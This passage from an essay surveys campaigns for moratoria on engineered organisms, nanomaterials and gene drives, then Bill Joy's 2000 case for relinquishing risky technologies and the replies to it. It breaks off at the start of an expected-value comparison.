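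In May 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the Berkeley test and barred the NIH from approving any other release. An appeals court lifted the wider ban the next year but kept the block on the Berkeley test until the agency had done a proper assessment. In April 1987 two teams sprayed altered bacteria on strawberries and potatoes in northern California. The treatment reduced frost damage, and monitors found little spread beyond the plots. The tests could not show whether use on a far larger scale would affect rainfall. No company ever brought the bacteria to market.

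Andrew Kimbrell, who had worked for Rifkin as a lawyer, founded the International Center for Technology Assessment in 1994 and used the same method. In 2006 the centre, Friends of the Earth and other groups petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate nanoparticles in sunscreens. The agency answered only in 2012, after the centre had sued. Kimbrell's other organisation, the Center for Food Safety, persuaded a federal court in 2007 to stop new planting of an alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the lower court had gone too far, and the Department of Agriculture completed its environmental study and approved the crop in January 2011. Lawsuits like these can delay a product and lead to a better study, but they rarely stop a product that the agency still wants to approve.

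### Sterile seeds

The Canada-based ETC Group (Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration) cared less about procedure than about who owns a technology. "Erosion" refers mainly to the loss of crop varieties and farmers' knowledge, and "concentration" to the power of large companies. Pat Mooney, its longtime director, had campaigned on seeds since the 1970s, when a few chemical companies began buying seed firms.

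In March 1998 the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture obtained a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. Farmers could sell the harvest but not replant it. Mooney's organisation, then called RAFI, named this "Terminator" technology and estimated that 1.4 billion people depended on seed that farmers had saved. The objection was that farmers would have to buy new seed from the company every year, and it applied even if the technology worked perfectly and the crop was not poisonous and did not escape.

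The campaign was effective. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in October 1999 not to sell sterile seeds. In May 2000 members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, which almost every country except the United States has joined, recommended against approving field tests until scientists had more data. They reaffirmed the recommendation in 2006, and nobody has sold the seeds.

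But companies used contracts and patents instead to stop farmers replanting saved seed. Monsanto made buyers of its patented soybeans agree not to save seed from the crop, and sued those who saved it anyway. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer who had bought mixed beans from a grain elevator, planted them and saved seed from the plants that survived weedkiller. Sterile seeds might have reduced the spread of engineered genes to neighbouring fields, which campaigners also feared. Anyone who opposes both corporate control of seed and the spread of engineered genes may therefore have to decide which matters more.

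### The nanotechnology moratorium

Opponents of engineered crops had reason to feel confident by 2002, because European governments had blocked new approvals since 1998 and Britain had a three-year moratorium on commercial growing. Some of the same groups then turned to nanotechnology, as Scientific American's *Nanotech* noted. In mid-2002 the ETC Group began calling for a moratorium on the use of synthetic nanoparticles, including in laboratories, according to its press release *Nanotech* (2004).

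It explained the demand in an 80-page report. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) presents nanotechnology as a move from manipulating genes to manipulating atoms, which industry was making while the public was still arguing about engineered food. The report treats "Atomtech" as four risky steps:

1. Companies mass-produce nanoparticles.
2. They build structures from atoms upwards.
3. Tiny machines manufacture products molecule by molecule.
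4. Engineers combine living and non-living matter, with the possibility of grey goo or of "green goo", its biological counterpart.

The campaigners wanted a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials but a complete stop to research on molecular manufacturing, according to Semiconductor Digest (2003). They also wanted the United Nations to lead the monitoring of companies, and an international forum to assess new technologies. Nanotechnology officials told the magazine that the campaigners' report raised important questions but that its recommendations were misguided.

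The case for a moratorium on nanomaterials rested on the effects of particle size. A gram of a substance has much more surface area as nanoparticles than as larger grains, so it may react more strongly, and the particles may be small enough to enter cells. Yet a company could sell a familiar material in nanoparticle form without new tests, because regulators had already approved the ordinary form. This was a good argument for testing but a weaker one for stopping research, since laboratories would have to make and handle nanoparticles to test them.

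Reason's *The Smaller the Better* found a contradiction in the campaign. Mooney wanted to delay nanotechnology, even though he had described it at a conference in the Philippines in November 2002 as a possible end to hunger, disease and material want. The two positions are consistent if one doubts, as the ETC Group did, that poor people would benefit from technology that a few companies had patented. Its researchers also warned that new materials could replace cotton, rubber and copper, and so ruin the countries that export them. But a moratorium would not change who held the patents, and it might even favour large companies, which can afford to wait.

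### Bits, atoms, neurons and genes

The ETC Group's most original idea was that nanotechnology would merge with other fields. In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which officials called NBIC. ETC Group's *The Little BANG Theory* renamed the combination BANG, for the bits, atoms, neurons and genes that these fields manipulate. The campaigners noted that promoters of the combination expected it to guarantee American military and economic dominance.

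The ETC Group shared Bill Joy's fear of self-copying machines but concentrated on ownership. It warned that if every industry came to depend on the same few techniques, the companies that held the basic patents could gain power over farming, medicine and manufacturing at once. Regulators would struggle to respond because separate offices handled food, chemicals and drugs. The group predicted the direction of research well, and scientists now routinely use AI to design proteins, but its forecast about ownership has been less accurate for nanotechnology. Nanotechnology became a collection of techniques used across many industries, and no company in it has a position like Monsanto's in seeds.

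### Prince Charles and the Royal Society

In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles had read *The Big Down* and was worried about grey goo. The story made nanotechnology a public issue in Britain but also made the critics easy to ridicule. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* placed the ETC Group beside Joy and Michael Crichton, whose thriller *Prey* (2002) is about a swarm of nanomachines that kills people. Charles wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression "grey goo" and did not believe that self-copying robots would eat the planet. He asked for more research on risks and quoted a retired Cambridge engineer who compared careless use of nanotechnology to thalidomide, the drug that had caused severe birth defects.

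By then the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their working group, led by the engineer Ann Dowling, published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* on 29 July 2004. The group took evidence from critics, scientists and companies. It found that most nanotechnology posed no new risks, because the structures are fixed inside something larger, such as a computer chip. It saw no evidence that anyone would build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future.

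They were worried, however, about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes that people might breathe in or that might reach soil and water. They recommended that regulators treat a substance in this form as a new chemical, that factories and laboratories treat it as hazardous, and that companies list it among a product's ingredients. They also recommended that a scientific committee approve such particles before companies put them in cosmetics, and that nobody release them to clean polluted ground until researchers knew more. The group rejected a general moratorium, but its proposals to ban one use temporarily and to presume a whole class of materials dangerous were closer to the ETC Group's position than most scientists would have expected in 2003.

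No government stopped research, and the US Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology in December 2003. But the ETC Group pointed out in July 2004 that governments were conceding that existing safety rules might be inadequate. Those concessions took years to become law. European Union rules have required cosmetics makers to mark nanomaterials on ingredient lists since 2013. The Soil Association, which certifies organic products in Britain, banned manufactured nanoparticles from them in 2008.

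### The French debate

The French government organised a national debate on nanotechnology, with public meetings in 17 cities between October 2009 and February 2010. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a small anti-technology group in Grenoble, decided to prevent it. Its members had opposed nanotechnology since the early 2000s, when the state and industry were building a large research centre in their city. Under the slogan "participer, c'est accepter" (to take part is to accept), they argued that the government had already chosen and funded the technology, so a debate could only teach the public to accept it.

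Protesters shouted and chanted until speakers gave up, including in Grenoble. The organisers cancelled several public meetings and moved others online, with the speakers in a closed room. The protesters' objection to the timing had some merit, because the government had announced major funding for nanotechnology in 2009, before the debate began. But they silenced residents and moderate critics, some of whom also wanted a moratorium. They also had no evidence that the debate would have won over everyone who attended.

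The research continued, but since 2013 French law has required companies to declare each year which nanomaterials they make, import or distribute, and how much of each. Environmental groups had won a commitment to this in negotiations with the government before the disruption, so the disruption did not lead to the law.

### From synthetic biology to AI-designed genes

After Craig Venter produced a laboratory-made genome in 2010, campaigners demanded rules for synthetic biology. In March 2012 Friends of the Earth, the International Center for Technology Assessment and the ETC Group published *The Principles for the Oversight of Synthetic Biology*, which 111 organisations endorsed. The document called for a moratorium on releasing or selling synthetic organisms until governments had studied the risks and written rules specifically for these organisms. It also called for companies to accept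 liability for damage and for a ban on using synthetic biology to change the human genome.

No major government adopted the moratorium. Companies have since sold vanilla flavouring, cosmetic ingredients and a meat-like protein made with engineered yeast. They usually keep the yeast in steel tanks, which makes escape less likely but does not protect vanilla farmers in Madagascar from competition.

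The ETC Group has worked on AI-designed genes since 2024, when it published *Black Box Biotechnology* with the African Centre for Biodiversity and Third World Network, a research and campaigning organisation based in Malaysia. AI programs learn patterns from huge collections of genetic sequences and use them to propose new sequences, much as a language model generates text. The three groups object that nobody can fully explain why a program produced a particular sequence, that companies train on genetic data from poorer countries without paying for it, and that the technology gives firms such as Google and Nvidia power over biology.

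The first objection matters for safety because regulators usually compare an engineered organism with a familiar relative and study the differences. A protein unlike any in nature gives them less to compare. The problem might extend to whole genomes. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write about 300 complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. However, a regulator can test what an organism does without knowing why a program designed it that way, just as breeders tested crops long before anyone could read a gene.

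### The 2025 votes on engineered wild species

Conservationists have had to decide whether to use these tools themselves. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has more than 1,500 members, including governments, charities and Indigenous peoples' organisations. The members voted on two motions at its congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. Motion 87 set out a policy on synthetic biology, and Motion 133 proposed a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems.

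More than 90 organisations supported the moratorium, according to Save Our Seeds' *No "Undo Button" for Nature* (2025). Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth told Grist that releases were "irreversible" and that there was no evidence they could be safe. Indigenous organisations wanted communities to have the right to refuse the technology before anyone used it in their territories. The American group Revive & Restore opposed the moratorium in *Innovation Wins* (2025), arguing that more than a million species were at risk of extinction and that conservationists could not risk excluding possible remedies. Each side had an open letter signed by over a hundred scientists.

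IUCN members approved the policy on 14 October (IUCN, *6th Sitting vote results*, 2025), with a majority of 88% according to Revive & Restore. The policy requires case-by-case assessment, and IUCN (2025) said it should not be read as support for or opposition to synthetic biology.

The moratorium motion took longer. The Australian foundation Minderoo argued that it conflicted with an earlier decision under the biodiversity treaty, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. On 15 October members accepted five amendments and then narrowly rejected the amended motion. IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) confirm the defeat but give no numbers. Campaigners at GMWatch say in *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) that they lost by a single vote. A motion needs a majority among governments and another among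 the remaining members, so one vote in either group could have decided it.

The campaigners lost narrowly, but the vote also showed how far they had moved from mainstream conservation groups. By GMWatch's count, 17 of the 19 British organisations that voted on Motion 87 supported it, including the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and WWF. The policy binds no government and asks for precaution, so GMWatch overstated its effect by calling it a "global green light". However, developers can now cite it when applying for permission.

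### Mosquitoes and the biodiversity treaty

Two months before the congress, campaigners won more from Burkina Faso's government than they later did from the conservation union. In Burkina Faso, a research project called Target Malaria had released about 16,000 engineered mosquitoes, which did not carry a self-spreading gene drive. The authorities stopped the work within about a week and later ended the project, citing biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, as UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* reports. Ali Tapsoba, who speaks for a Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on such research because reducing mosquito numbers might affect other species unpredictably.

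Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa, so delaying gene drives could result in many deaths. Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito, but Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Ifedayo Adetifa, who once led Nigeria's disease control agency, takes a position between the two sides. He wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision.

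Governments argued about similar questions under the biodiversity treaty in 2026. In July, Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) asked them to help developing countries assess and regulate synthetic biology first. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) called for money for research instead of more assessments. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity's *Agenda Item 5. Synthetic biology* (2026) said that many wild species are sacred, and that little is known about how engineered microbes and corals would affect native ones.

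Delegates at the July meeting in Nairobi left much of the draft in square brackets, which mark disputed text. They could not even agree to say that they lacked a clear method for spotting new developments and assessing their effects. At the treaty conference in Yerevan, which ended on 31 October, governments adopted one decision on synthetic biology and another on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

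### What happened with engineered crops

The health harms that campaigners predicted from eating engineered crops have not appeared. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published the most thorough review in 2016. Its members read some 900 studies and heard from critics. They compared disease in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten engineered food for two decades, with disease in western Europe, where people had eaten little. They found no pattern linking the food to cancer, obesity, kidney disease, allergies or autism. The committee cautioned that small or slow effects are hard to detect in any food.

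In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported the best-known contrary result, that rats fed engineered maize developed tumours. He had used small groups of a strain of rat that often develops tumours anyway. The journal that published the article retracted it in 2013, and another journal republished it in 2014.

Critics were right that companies could not keep engineered crops contained. In 2000 a coalition that included Friends of the Earth found StarLink maize in taco shells. Regulators had approved the maize only for animals because it might cause allergies in people. Companies recalled some 300 products. Government doctors tested people who reported reactions and found no sign that the maize had caused them. In 2006 traces of an unapproved engineered rice turned up in the American harvest. Export markets closed, and the rice's developer, Bayer, later agreed to pay farmers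 up to $750 million. An engineered lawn grass also escaped from test plots in Oregon and still grows wild there.

The largest environmental harm came from the way farmers used the crops. Because some soybeans and maize could survive the weedkiller glyphosate, farmers sprayed it year after year, until resistant weeds spread across millions of acres. Farmers then went back to older chemicals, including dicamba, which drifted onto neighbours' fields in 2017 and damaged about 3.6 million acres of soybeans. Glyphosate also killed much of the milkweed that monarch caterpillars eat. By contrast, cotton and maize that make their own insecticide have generally allowed farmers to spray less.

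The evidence on farmers' incomes is mixed. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 analysis of 147 studies found that engineered crops had raised farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in poorer countries. Figures on suicides among Indian farmers show no surge after engineered cotton was introduced, contrary to the claim that it caused a wave of them. But Mooney was right about concentration in the seed industry. After a round of mergers that ended in 2018, four companies sold more than half of the world's commercial seed. Engineered crops contributed to this concentration, as did patents and weak competition law.

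### What happened with nanomaterials

Nanomaterials vary too much to be judged as a single group. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected long, stiff carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw the same early damage that asbestos causes. Short or tangled nanotubes did not have this effect. The World Health Organization's cancer agency later classed one type of stiff nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others. These findings support the Royal Society group's advice to treat loose nanotubes as hazardous.

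The sunscreens that Friends of the Earth campaigned against look much safer. Australian regulators reviewed the studies several times and concluded that their nanoparticles mostly stay in the outer, dead layer of skin. The safety of nanoparticles in food is less certain. In 2021 European food safety officials decided they could no longer consider titanium dioxide, a white colouring, safe, partly because some of its particles are nano-sized and might damage DNA. The European Union banned it from food in 2022, but Canadian regulators examined much the same evidence and allowed it.

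Campaigners have sometimes relied on weak evidence. In 2006 about 100 Germans had breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the ETC Group renewed its call for a moratorium. Government scientists then found no nanoparticles in the spray. In 2009 Chinese doctors reported that seven women had developed serious lung disease, and two had died, after working for months with a spray containing nanoparticles. The women had worked in a room without proper ventilation, so other fumes may have been responsible.

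The campaigners' worst fears remain untested. Nobody has released a gene drive into the wild or built a molecular factory, and nanomaterials have not been in soil and water long enough for anyone to know what small amounts do over several decades. The good record of engineered food is weak evidence that gene drives are safe, because breeders design crops to stay in fields and a gene drive is meant to spread.

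| Demand | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No patents on living things | US Supreme Court allowed them | 1980 |
| Stop the release of frost-preventing bacteria | Court blocked the test; it went ahead three years later | 1984, 1987 |
| Ban sterile "Terminator" seeds | Treaty members advised against field tests; no company sold the seeds | 2000, 2006 |
| Halt new engineered crops in Europe | Governments blocked approvals for about six years | 1998–2004 |
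| Stop research on molecular manufacturing | No government agreed | 2003 |
| Moratorium on new nanomaterials | No general halt; European labels and a French register | 2013 |
| Moratorium on synthetic organisms | No major government agreed | 2012 |
| Moratorium on engineering wild species | IUCN members narrowly rejected it and adopted a case-by-case policy | October 2025 |
| Halt Target Malaria's work in Burkina Faso | Government suspended the project and later ended it | From August 2025 |
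| Put assessment first under the biodiversity treaty | Governments disputed the draft in July and adopted a decision in October | 2026 |

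## Bill Joy, Bill McKibben and the case for giving up selected technologies

Most campaigners for moratoria wanted governments to examine a product before companies sold it. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, went further in his April 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) could end the human race, and that people should therefore stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge (Joy, 2000).

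### Why Joy was hard to dismiss

Joy had helped build the technology he warned about. At Berkeley he developed a widely used version of the Unix operating system, and he later worked on microprocessors and the Java programming language. He said he was not a Luddite, and he thought the Industrial Revolution had improved everyone's life immeasurably. He expected genetic engineering to treat or cure most diseases, and he approved of golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, as long as scientists developed it carefully.

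Joy dated his unease to autumn 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that quotes the passage about people drifting into dependence on machines, and names Theodore Kaczynski as its author only on the next page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had seriously injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he might easily have been the next target. He still saw "some merit in the reasoning" in the passage.

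Joy found support for his worries in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared people to South American marsupials. Placental mammals from North America eliminated nearly all of those marsupials within a few thousand years of the two continents joining. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, but that governments could tax the robots to support people, perhaps for a long time. When Joy raised his worries with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

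Joy had more authority on some of the three technologies than on others. He had once concluded that nanotechnology might never work, and changed his mind in 1999 because a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules were now practical. He knew much more about how engineers fail. After two decades of trying to make computers reliable, he believed that people overestimate their ability to design complicated things, and he expected the designers of intelligent machines to do the same.

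### Copies, knowledge and profit

Joy feared GNR above all because its products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered virus or a robot that builds robots could multiply after its release, so a small accident might become a very large one. He had seen programs spread across computer networks and thought that at worst they took down a network, which now seems to understate the danger. In 2017 the malicious software NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world, disrupted ports and hospitals, and caused damage that the American government put at about $10 billion.

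Joy also thought that GNR would let individuals cause mass destruction. Building nuclear weapons had, for a time, required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large organisations. He expected GNR to require only knowledge, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". His example came from *The White Plague*, Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who, maddened by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. Joy remarked that the world was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician rather than a molecular biologist.

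There was already some evidence against this claim. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and tried repeatedly to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it is not known to have made anyone seriously ill with either. Its members could read about these weapons but lacked the practical skill to make them work. Only nerve gas killed anyone in the cult's chemical and biological attacks on the public.

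Finally, Joy worried that companies were developing GNR for profit, through a series of steps that each looked sensible, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories. He took the atomic bomb as a warning that such projects are hard to stop once under way. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists working on the bomb thought the effort should perhaps stop. Their leader, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued for going on, and Joy suspected that the physicists continued mainly because their first test was so close.

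### What Joy wanted people to give up

Joy considered other ways to avoid disaster. Some people proposed settling other planets, but that would leave most of humanity behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. K. Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would protect living things as an immune system protects a body. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere, just as immune systems sometimes attack the body.

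Joy concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban in 1972. American officials had realised that such weapons took enormous effort to invent but were then easy for others to copy. For genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, Joy wanted inspections of laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and accepted that companies and individuals would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, refuse dangerous work and report colleagues who did it.

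The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a poor model for an agreement to give up dangerous research because it included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for about 20 years. Joy also never listed the research he wanted to stop. His support for golden rice shows that he did not mean all of genetics, but his critics could reasonably ask where he would draw the line. Even if no agreement to stop the research could work, he might still be right about the danger.

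### Whose odds of extinction

In 2002, Bell wrongly credited Joy with estimating a 30 to 50% chance of extinction. Bell repeated the figure in The Futurist's *Exploring the 'Singularity'* (2003) and added a date, around 2030.

Joy gave no odds or date of his own. He reported that the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% or more, and that Kurzweil saw "a better than even chance of making it through". Bell apparently combined the two into a range, with Leslie's minimum as the bottom and Kurzweil's remark as the top. But Leslie's estimate covered the next five centuries and every possible cause of extinction, including nuclear war and asteroids. Bell also quoted Joy as saying that "we could be the last generation of humans", a sentence that does not appear in the *Wired* article.

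Both estimates were educated guesses. Joy's argument barely depends on them, since he needed only to show that the risk was too large to ignore. But readers who learned of the figures through Bell would have thought that a leading computer scientist had calculated them.

### Max More's reply

Max More, a philosopher who led Extropy Institute, the main extropian organisation, answered Joy within weeks. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He thought six billion people would never agree to it, and that a partial agreement would disarm responsible developers while others carried on.

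Max More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God requires little sacrifice and may prevent an infinite loss. He thought Joy had made relinquishment look like an equally small sacrifice by leaving out the people whom new medicines would save. More described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" that takes people one at a time. His criticism was slightly unfair, because Joy had acknowledged that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might bring cures and longer lives, though Joy had not tried to estimate how many people would die without them.

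In its reply, Extropy Institute also accused Joy of ignoring Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with machines instead of competing with them. Joy had in fact discussed the idea, and doubted that a mind copied into a robot would still be the same person, or even human. More, who promised to take up that question separately, recommended absorbing each advance as it came, so that machines would become part of us.

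Their deepest disagreement was about values. More wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because he thought survival alone was not enough and valued the free search for knowledge. People may risk their own lives for knowledge, but More was also accepting a risk for billions of others who might not share his priorities.

### Brown and Duguid on society

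John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, questioned how Joy made predictions. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that self-copying technologies were a serious challenge. But they thought that people who looked only at technology got "tunnel vision", which made one future seem unavoidable. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists had expected nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened, because governments, courts, markets and protesters all influenced the outcome. Brown and Duguid saw the same process in the resistance to engineered food.

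In *Response to Bill Joy and Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, a version of the same reply, they also argued that the PalmPilot pocket organiser and the Game Boy had beaten more complex rivals because their designers had allowed for users' limited patience.

This is good evidence against the idea that technology follows a fixed course. It is weaker evidence against Joy's worst case, because someone releasing a plague, unlike a company, doesn't need willing customers. Society also had decades to adapt to nuclear weapons while only a few governments could build them, an advantage Joy predicted GNR would remove.

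Brown and Duguid doubted that robots would soon rival people, because robots had no social life from which to learn language and common sense. Engineers have since partly worked around this by training programs on enormous amounts of human writing.

### How fast grey goo could spread

Joy's most vivid example was grey goo, which he thought could begin with a simple laboratory accident. That same spring, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published the first detailed calculations of how it might spread. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated that the smallest machine able to live on all kinds of living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds.

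If nothing slows the machines down, the time they take to consume all life is

t = τ × ln(M/m)

where τ is the copying time, m is the mass of one machine and M is the total mass of machines that the carbon in living things could supply. With τ at 100 seconds, m at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and M at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, the answer is about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

The machines would also need about a month to spread across the Earth on the wind from a single place, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could reduce that to 40 minutes.

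Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that the machines would give off about 100 million joules per kilogram built. At full speed they would boil or burn the living matter they needed as food. If they worked slowly enough to add only about 4°C to global warming, they would need about 20 months to finish, and he thought satellites would detect them well before then.

| Scenario | What the machines use | Freitas's estimate |
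|---|---|---|
| Grey goo without limits | Living matter, ignoring heat and travel | Just over two hours to consume all life |
| Grey goo limited by heat | Living matter, with about 4°C of extra warming | About 20 months |
| "Gray dust" | Sunlight and gases in the air | Two days to block the sun, with about 3.5 hours' warning |
| "Gray lichen" | Sunlight and minerals in rock | About 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life |

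The dust is the hardest case for his conclusion that defenders would have enough warning. He proposed catching it with a very fine net carried by nanomachines launched from a million sites. The net would sweep the atmosphere once in about 24 hours. The dust would spread much more slowly once it had blocked the sun, so the net might still work, but only if it had already been built.

The calculations soon drew criticism. The programmer Hal Finney, writing to the extropians' mailing list in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a vague debate. But some of the proposed defences would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year, and Finney thought that grey goo could destroy the world ten times over before anyone could build such defences. Yudkowsky agreed. Robert Bradbury replied to Yudkowsky that existing sensors could find very small hot spots.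 That answers the doubt about detection, but people would still need a way to destroy the machines they found. Peter McCluskey questioned whether waste heat would limit the machines as much as Freitas assumed. Machines that gave off a thousandth as much heat could work about a thousand times faster at the same temperature, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

Joy was not reassured either, and later in 2000 he complained about the dangers of the shield itself. Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle replied in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that attempts to block research would fail and mainly delay responsible groups working on defences.

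### Factories that cannot copy themselves in the wild

Drexler answered the fear of grey goo by arguing that useful nanotechnology does not need free-living machines that copy themselves. He made this case with Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, in the 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". Early writers had imagined swarms of tiny assemblers because one assembler would take far too long to build anything large, and the swarm would first have to multiply. Phoenix and Drexler argued that fixed factories could increase production just as quickly, because people could instruct one factory to build the parts of a second. Such a factory could not move, feed on natural materials or evolve, and it would stop if its owners cut off its power, purified chemicals or instructions.

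They concluded that governments could and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-copying nanomachine. Freitas had likewise called for an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life out of non-biological parts. Two of Joy's best-informed critics therefore agreed with him that people should give up the most dangerous machines, but disagreed with him about how much other research had to be given up too.

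### The three dangers in 2026

Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers would probably come within 20 years, but more than 20 years later nobody has built one. The researchers in Ottawa who place carbon atoms two at a time have shown only that one chemical step works, and Freitas's calculations still describe hypothetical machines.

Joy's predictions about computers were much more accurate. He expected that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. A single leading AI chip already performs more than a million times as many operations per second as those computers did, though the operations are simpler. The improvement came from ordinary silicon rather than the molecular circuits that had alarmed him. AI systems now do much of the work of skilled programmers and have solved famous problems in mathematics.

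Joy's claim that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would need no rare materials or large facilities is only partly right for AI. Companies train the strongest systems in huge data centres full of scarce chips, which makes the work easier to notice than he expected. But a finished system is a file that can be copied, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

More had called genetic engineering an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. That judgement looks weaker now. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered by post. A Canadian team later rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. No one has yet used an engineered disease to kill large numbers of people. But since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have added safeguards to some of their strongest models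 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. AI might supply some of the practical guidance that Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

Some biologists have already chosen relinquishment. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life. Such bacteria might escape both immune systems and natural predators and multiply unchecked. The group, which included researchers who had once hoped to make mirror bacteria, asked colleagues to stop pursuing that goal unless evidence showed it was safe, but to continue related work that did not carry the same danger.

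### McKibben on having enough

Joy could in principle have changed his mind if someone had made GNR safe. Bill McKibben, an American environmental writer, thought some of its uses would still be wrong. In *Enough* (2003), he argued that enhancing humans would remove the limits that give their lives meaning.

McKibben began his argument with a marathon he had run. His time mattered to nobody else, but the effort had shown him what he could do. If his parents had bought him genes for extra stamina, he thought, he could not have known whether the achievement was his own. He believed a child engineered to be cheerful or musical would face the same doubt. Children can rebel against strict parents, he argued, but they could not escape a choice their parents had built into every cell.

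McKibben also expected competition to take away the parents' freedom. Once some families enhanced their children, others would have to follow, and each year's improvements would make older children seem outdated. He accepted treatments that repair genes in a sick person's body, because the changes do not pass to later generations. He opposed changing the genes of embryos, and extended his argument to machines that would do all our work and technologies that would let people live indefinitely. He thought that without effort or death, people would have little reason to choose one thing over another.

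McKibben shared much with the deep ecologists. In *The End of Nature* (1989) he had mourned the loss of a world independent of people, since people had altered the climate of even the most remote places. This is close to George Sessions's idea of wildness, and both men wanted societies to accept limits on growth. But the argument of *Enough* centres on people. McKibben objected to designing a child because of what it would do to that child's life, whereas a deep ecologist would object to replacing wild salmon even if no person ever missed them. He also regarded the ability to hold back from something we could do as a special human gift.

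The career of the Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta weakens McKibben's marathon example. Mäntyranta, who won seven Olympic medals in the 1960s, had a rare inherited mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than normal. He still had to train and race, and few people would call his victories meaningless. McKibben could answer that nobody designed Mäntyranta to ski. In that case the harm comes from being made for someone else's purpose, and the argument applies much less to adults who choose to enhance themselves.

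McKibben's view of death has a similar problem. Americans born in 1900 could expect to live about 47 years, and their descendants, who can expect about three decades more, do not seem to find life emptier. He could still be right that a life with no end would be different, but that would not be a reason to refuse a treatment that added another 30 years.

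## How to weigh benefits against a catastrophe

Bill Joy and Max More both expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to bring great benefits and serious dangers. They reached opposite conclusions about whether to go ahead, partly because they followed different rules for making decisions under uncertainty. People with different rules can disagree even if they accept the same odds.

### Expected value and the worst case

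Economists usually recommend choosing the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 5% chance of causing a loss L. Its expected value is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × L

which is positive only if L is below 1,900.

That calculation assumes refusing the technology carries no risk. If refusing leaves a 3% risk of the same loss, perhaps from a natural pandemic that the technology could have stopped, then accepting it raises the risk by only two percentage points, so the limit rises to 95 ÷ 0.02, or 4,750.

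| Risk of the loss if society refuses | Expected value favours the technology if L is below |
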